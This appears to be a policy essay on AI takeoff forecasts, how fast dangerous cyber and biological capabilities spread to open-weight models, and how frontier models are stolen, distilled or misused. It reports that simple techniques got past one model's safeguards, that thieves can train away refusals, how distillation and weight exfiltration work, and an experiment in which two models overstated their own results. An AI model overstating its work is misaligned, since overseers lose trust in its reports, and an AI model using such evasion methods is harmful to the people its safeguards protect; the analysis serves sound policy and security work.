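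In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The forecasters also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

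Several methods gave dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because most of them use figures from one company, Anthropic, and an error in those figures could affect most of the results.

These forecasts are also sensitive to assumptions that are hard to check. METR, a group that evaluates AI, uses eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), while the AI Futures Model uses 33. METR complains that changing one parameter in the larger model could move its predicted date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially.

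In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But by November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Older surveys are little help because their questions were about when AI would arrive, not how fast it would improve afterwards. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, the median AI academic expected machines to outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but not to fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

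### What could slow the loop

AI researchers run on chips and also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same capacity for experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of each. The second equation then becomes d*K*/d*t* = *S*^½, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At *r* = 1.5, ten doublings take nearly nine years instead of the earlier 26 months.

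AI could find ways around a shortage of compute for experiments. Lifland suggests that a developer with a vast amount of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments, and Eth and Davidson also think workarounds are possible. But some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs. Davidson observes that if much progress depends on these algorithms, it could be much slower without more compute.

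Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. A new model takes months to train from scratch, so if every gain required a new model, each round would take at least that long. But more efficient methods can shorten training, and some gains require no training. GPT-6 Astra's leap on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, for example, came only from better software around the model.

Tasks that AI still does badly also limit how much it can speed up research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% limits the gain to tenfold. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become by looking at how much code they produced, and readers raised this point about his analysis. If people can't do the rest of their work any faster, extra code may add little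 progress. Going from very fast research to fully automated research therefore depends on the last few tasks, which may be the hardest for AI.

### Evidence from 2026

The strongest evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the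 cause.

The public evidence for this is more limited than the headline suggests. It rests mainly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores, and many of those benchmarks are nearly saturated. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other developers. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

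METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length and did not require AI to do any research. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the doubling at Anthropic seems to have come on top of that earlier acceleration. A new training method could still have caused part of the doubling, and METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025.

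People outside the AI companies may have trouble seeing that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that data from the public models alone could instead reflect a single jump in ability when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

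If METR is right, AI must be multiplying research labour far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

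The twelvefold figure gives the estimate some support, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its new model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and investment. But in November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

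These statements are hard to reconcile fully. AI might be a major factor without having changed the overall rate, its contribution might have grown in the weeks between the statements, or Anthropic might be further along. The October report included measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

An Epoch AI experiment, described in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, came closer to testing research taste. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results don't cleanly test whether they could have invented it.

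This is compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". AI can greatly speed up a team while people still supply most of the important ideas. The equations above apply only once AI supplies those ideas as well.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considers each link in the loop separately. He now thinks the link from better AI to more research labour is much stronger than he did, because a modest improvement in AI recently produced a large increase in research labour. His view of how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute has changed less. Progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, which rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. But compute could still become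 a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible. He is slightly more optimistic than before about how much progress a given research effort buys. Overall, he thinks the evidence favours acceleration but isn't overwhelming, and he is less confident of acceleration than the AI Futures Project is.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive August forecast from the project's own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a large miss is good reason to think that progress is faster than they had assumed, but also a reason not to rely heavily on the model's predictions for 2027, even after they have adjusted it to fit the new data.

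Other forecasters also changed their minds that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He also notes that many sceptics remain.

### Fast research and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to transform the economy is compatible with a short transition to superintelligence, because the feedback loop only needs the developer itself to adopt AI quickly. The developer needs no regulator's approval to use AI in its own research, and its staff are already used to working with it. Superintelligence could therefore exist before most hospitals had decided whether to buy the previous year's model.

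This reply works best for abilities that AI can practise inside a datacentre. A developer can test a new training method or a piece of code there, but not how well an AI would run a hospital. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Software research might therefore produce AI far beyond any human programmer or mathematician some years before it produces AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual work. The transition, by the definition used here, would still be going on, but much of the danger from misuse would already have arrived.

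Slow industries would also matter more if the software loop weakened. In some of the AI Futures Model's simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence is not reached until more compute is available. The pace then depends on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations.

Even in that case, progress need not return to its old rate. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster, even if it never kept accelerating. Ten years of progress would then take three to five years.

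## How long a new capability stays with the leading developers

Most people who might misuse AI will never train a leading model. The diffusion lag is the time they have to wait until a dangerous ability becomes cheap enough to reproduce, or until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it.

### Why old capabilities get cheap while new ones get dearer

The best model in the world costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any particular model keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for *i* dollars of training compute as:

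*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the number of operations the money buys, which rises as chips improve, and *f*ₐ is the performance those operations produce, which rises as methods improve.

These improvements let more people reach each level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the richest developers also get a better model for the same money. This performance effect lets them keep finding new capabilities first while their older ones spread. They have also widened the gap by spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

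A better model doesn't always protect against a worse one. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader there has almost no advantage left. Pilz and colleagues worry about dangerous abilities that level off in the same way, and about fields where attack is easier than defence. Even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous abilities may never need a frontier model at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

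Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the falling cost to distinguish two kinds of policy. A policy with a "frontier target" applies to whichever models are currently the best, so it can concentrate on the few projects with the most compute. One with a "fixed-capability target" applies to a particular ability wherever it appears, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and the number of people it must cover grows every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

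### How long an actor with less money has to wait

Suppose the leader trains a model with some dangerous ability, and another actor has 1/*B* of the leader's budget. If the cost of reproducing the model falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is 1/*g*^*t* of what the leader paid. The actor can afford it once *g*^*t* = *B*, which gives:

*t* = ln *B* / ln *g*

| Actor's budget compared with the leader's | Wait if *g* = 3 | Wait if *g* = 4 | Wait if *g* = 10 |
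|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| One millionth | 12.6 years | 10 years | 6 years |

In Pilz and colleagues' older figures, the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years, a gain of 1.4-fold a year. Better methods for classifying images halved the compute needed every nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gains gives a *g* of about 3.6. The closest figure to *g* for current AI is Genewein and colleagues' estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year.

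If the actor's budget grows by a factor *h* each year, the wait falls to ln *B* / (ln *g* + ln *h*). If *g* is 4 and the budget doubles every year, an actor who starts with a thousandth of the leader's money waits 3.3 years instead of 5.

If AI speeds up AI research, *g* could rise, and at *g* = 16 the five-year wait would fall to two and a half years. But the actor has to know the new methods to benefit from them, and leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such methods to spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery by rivals. A faster takeoff could therefore shorten the wait for methods that spread, but lengthen the leader's advantage from methods that stay secret.

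Companies close to the frontier have caught up much faster than the formula suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with about an eleventh of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Because this compares operations rather than dollars, only better methods can close the gap. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, methods improve about 2.7-fold a year, so matching GPT-5 with that much compute should have taken about two and a half years. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index, a difference well inside the margin of error.

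Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the figure would have to be about seven times too high to explain the whole difference. Followers can read published research, and they know which goals are achievable because somebody has achieved them. Some also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

An attacker doesn't need to train a model if a well-funded company publishes the weights of one that has the capability. The attacker then has to wait until some company catches up with the leading developers and decides to publish, which currently takes months. If all such companies stopped publishing, a small group that had to train its own model could again wait years for the capability.

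### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the limited time people have to prepare for a capability they know attackers will soon have. It begins when experts can clearly foresee the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer can therefore begin before any model has the capability, in which case it is longer than the diffusion lag. Toner thought it had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of this.

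Developers can make the buffer last longer by keeping new frontier models private and releasing open equivalents only months or years later. Better forecasting can make it start earlier. Toner, for example, approves of trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

Much of the work to do in that time doesn't involve AI. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. She also suggests that defenders build tools on the best models before attackers get comparable ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest something similar, and some people go further and argue that the best models can always defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases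 but is only one part of adaptation.

Toner warns that the strategy may fail if progress is very fast. If several new kinds of misuse arrive in less than a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps AI that people cannot control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". The forecasts described in the previous section make that pace quite plausible. Screening rules and vaccine factories take years to put in place, so a buffer of a few months won't be enough unless the work is well under way when the buffer begins.

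The leading developers' head start could also end without warning. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and nobody could recall those models. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose sharply when only the software around the model changed, which suggests how large such a sudden gain could be.

### How far behind open-weight models are

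For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the earlier model's. The average gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

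Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

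The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measures the lag. In May, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, was roughly level overall with a leading American model from six months earlier, and level in cyber ability with one from four months earlier. The assessment estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved.

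The measured gap between models depends on the test. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so the test barely separated them. On a private test in which models translate programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models only on cyber ability, using two kinds of test. The first is 70 separate tasks, from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience. The second is a set of "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier on the tasks and nearly seven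 on the ranges. AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and the ranges have no active defenders.

The newest measurements are also of cyber ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's results for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Claude, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on three new and better-defended ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

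| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
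| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, to the release of the weights |

Measurements differ on whether the lag is growing. Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber ability fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven, and has stayed roughly the same since. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate for 2026. Nobody has measured the lag in the same way for help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

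All of these figures measure the time between public releases. The leading developers have their models for some time before releasing them, so the gap is longer when counted from a capability's first appearance. That extra time helps society only if somebody uses it to prepare.

Someone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on datacentre chips. An attacker would have to rent these, and the rental company might notice. Smaller models avoid this obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Toner had put the delay at "only a couple of years".

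Running costs can fall even faster. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task at list prices, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The cost of the computing itself may not have fallen 45-fold, since list prices reflect whatever profit or subsidy the seller chooses, but someone paying for thousands of attempts cares about the price.

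### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest attempt so far to create a buffer on purpose began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic kept the model off the market and launched Project Glasswing, which gave it to selected organisations for defence. Anthropic describes the model as the first AI able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) from start to finish on its own.

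That June, Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models.

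The length of Anthropic's head start depends on which developer it is compared with. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. With some of their safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the available goals on CAISI's test of exploit building and GPT-5.5 achieved 41%, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. By late June, a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

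Ordinary customers waited nine weeks for a model of the same class as Mythos. On 9 June Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An attacker could now use a Mythos-class model, but only through Anthropic's service.

Attackers who wanted their own copy of a model with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had to wait a little under five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that such models "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards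 64% to 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had its own release policy to defend, so its conclusion should be checked against another source. Epoch also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cyber ability, but puts it six to seven months behind the leading models. Counting back from its release gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, so GLM-5.3 would not quite have caught up with Mythos Preview. Even so, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and might have been expected to stay ahead of open-weight models for about a year, but it probably didn't.

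Glasswing's partners used those few months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of the flaws might have been found anyway, and finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Chmura warned in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase. Even a repair can help attackers until users install it. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had the update.

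By then people had begun to call the month "Black October" because of a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Such disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding flaws, but they show that the repairs were far from finished when the head start ended.

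Z.ai objected to restricted access altogether. Baptista and Chen report that it argued open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, since the organisations Anthropic left out also had to defend themselves, many with less money and fewer staff. But publishing the weights gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Selling access with safeguards, as Anthropic did from June, reaches many more defenders than Glasswing did and keeps the weights private.

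### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small rogue states for good. They propose controls at three points:

- **Chips.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They would license sales, inspect datacentres and require chips that can report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled.
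- **Weights and research.** Developers would guard these against terrorists and disloyal staff, and countries would agree never to publish the weights of an AI as capable as an expert virologist.
- **Use.** Companies would train models to refuse, filter requests and check who their customers are, while giving virologists and other legitimate researchers fuller access.

None of these barriers has to be perfect, because several imperfect ones together are meant to stop most attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have helped keep catastrophes rare. They argue that controlling chips would work similarly because compute mainly determines how capable a model is. They give a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance.

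Toner accepts their premises that AI could make terrorist attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society isn't ready. But because the cost of any fixed capability falls, the controls would have to reach more people each year and would still work less well. Export controls might limit how many countries can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. The correlation between compute and performance doesn't remove this problem, because the compute needed for a given performance keeps shrinking.

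The two sides are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner supports limited controls that delay the spread of a capability, and observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent access indefinitely, but their red line on publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills would be useful even as a temporary measure. It would apply to the few companies that can afford to train such a model, so enforcing it would not require searching people's homes, and it could extend the time before others get the capability from months to years.

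The red line would work only if Chinese companies accepted it, because they publish the best open-weight models. If only American companies were restricted, attackers would download Chinese models instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could agree out of self-interest, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous weapons while remaining enemies. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one Chinese company accepts that some models need care before release, though two weeks is far too short to repair the world's software.

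Whether it is better to release weights or hold them back also depends on the threat. Software companies can repair many flaws within months, so even a short delay before a capability spreads helps against hackers. Better defences against pandemics take years to build, and one mistake could kill millions of people, so the case for holding back weights is much stronger in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues choose their red line for this reason.

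Toner's main objection is also weaker if the transition is short. Controls that would become intolerable or useless after ten years might hold for two, and two years could cover most of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the transition lasts a decade or more, the controls will probably fail before it ends, and society will have to rely on the adaptations it has made by then.

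## How advanced models are stolen and how well they are protected

A developer's head start gives society time to prepare only while the developer keeps control of its models. A thief can steal a model without waiting for a company to publish its weights, and may take one that nobody outside the developer has used. Anthropic's staff, for example, rely heavily on an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

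### Four kinds of loss

| What the developer loses | What the thief gets | Compute the thief still needs | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The whole model, for good | Enough to run it | Outside filters and account checks are gone at once, and the thief can train away the refusals |
| Training methods | The knowledge to build a similar model, and perhaps better ones later | A full training run, then enough to run the result | The thief decides whether to add any |
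| Unauthorised use | The model's help until the developer notices | None | They depend on how the intruder got in |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a model the copier owns | Enough to train and run the copier's model | The copier decides whether to add any |

Methods are easier to carry than weights, since an important idea may fit in a message or in an engineer's memory. They also stay useful for longer, because a thief can apply them to the next model. A thief could steal them through office software. In October 2026, red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, got into Anthropic's Slack, where its staff exchange messages, through flaws in other companies' products. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this the scariest of the recent hacks and notes that OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack. A spy who used the same route could have read whatever researchers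 discussed there.

Some stolen findings can do harm even if the thief has no access to an advanced model. US officials revealed in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Someone who stole that work could use it to read other people's secrets.

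Distillation doesn't require breaking in anywhere. The copier sends the original model many prompts *x*, collects its answers *y*, and trains another model to answer the same way. Training adjusts that model's weights *θ* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

*P* is the probability that the copier's model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the sum covers all the pairs collected. *L* falls as the copier's model becomes more likely to answer as the original did. The copier's model learns only what the answers reveal, so it may lack abilities that the prompts didn't test. It may also lack the original's refusals, because the copier can delete them from the training data.

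Because weights are also much larger than the transcripts used for distillation, a limit on outgoing traffic can make stealing weights much harder but does nothing to prevent distillation. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes). A connection carrying 100 megabytes a second would copy them in under three hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the copy takes more than eleven days, during which someone may notice. Ten thousand transcripts of 30 kilobytes each total only 300 megabytes, and they leave through the ordinary service that customers pay for.

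### Using a model without permission

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, some contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorized access to the model. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to several models, including Mythos Preview. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), takes these details from Anthropic's own account.

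The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks before anyone noticed. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster repair. Anthropic says the contractors didn't reach any weights or customer data, and after reviewing the logs it considers the risk low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, and would worry far more that they used the model for distillation.

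People who are allowed to use a model can also end up using it without its safeguards. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all its human-feedback contractors' traffic without the filters that block help with biological weapons, even though it is one of the companies that pays most attention to this risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers this the most serious disclosure in the August report. About 50,000 people had access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, flagged 62 that didn't come from deliberate testing, and found no worrying misuse in them.

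Stolen keys can harm customers too. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's account or key against that customer's own systems, and that it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who now pay for a service that stores nothing.

### Distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists the copying of American work as one reason the US lead over China is shrinking. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*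 (2026) notes that the report names Moonshot and DeepSeek again. Three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, also described distillation campaigns in September 2026.

These accusations come from a competitor and the government of a rival country, but the method is well understood and the companies have a strong motive. Distillation may partly explain how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, but nobody outside these companies can say how much it contributed.

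Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them really improves another model at coding, hacking or biology. Sixteen million exchanges is far above that transcript threshold, even if a long conversation contains many exchanges.

A model's reasoning is the most useful thing to copy, since it shows another model how to reach an answer. Anthropic has therefore long shown users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the original. Claude Fable 5 also often writes short passages between actions when it uses software tools. Anthropic added a step for this model in which a smaller model condenses most of these passages before the user sees them.

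To test the defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its own service and measured how much the models improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. When Anthropic wrote the report, the defences covered only Fable 5, and the company described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them. They also have a drawback for honest customers, who see less of what the model is doing for them.

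Distillation is slower and less complete than theft, and the copier must already be a capable AI developer. It probably contributes to misuse mainly when companies copy a dangerous ability and then publish the weights.

### Five levels of protection

RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on national security, published a scale in 2024 for how well a developer protects its weights. It covers digital and physical routes, and each level is defined by the attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

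| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' hackers, in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same states' hackers, in most of their top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 concern much the same attackers but differ in how much a state is willing to spend on a particular target. A government might treat today's models as one target among hundreds and later decide that stealing the next one is its top priority. A developer at SL4 would then become vulnerable even if its defences were as strong as before. If AI near human level looks like the last step before superintelligence, governments will probably make that decision during the transition, and developers would need SL5 to be safe from them.

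### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence. Its sources for the rating were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

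Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since outside reviewers can't see every control and may miss weaknesses as well as strengths. But it matters less to whether a capable state could steal the models, because Anthropic itself says it can't reliably stop one. Its August report says its security isn't meant to handle sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets the standard of stopping such attackers. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, and nobody claims it has reached SL4.

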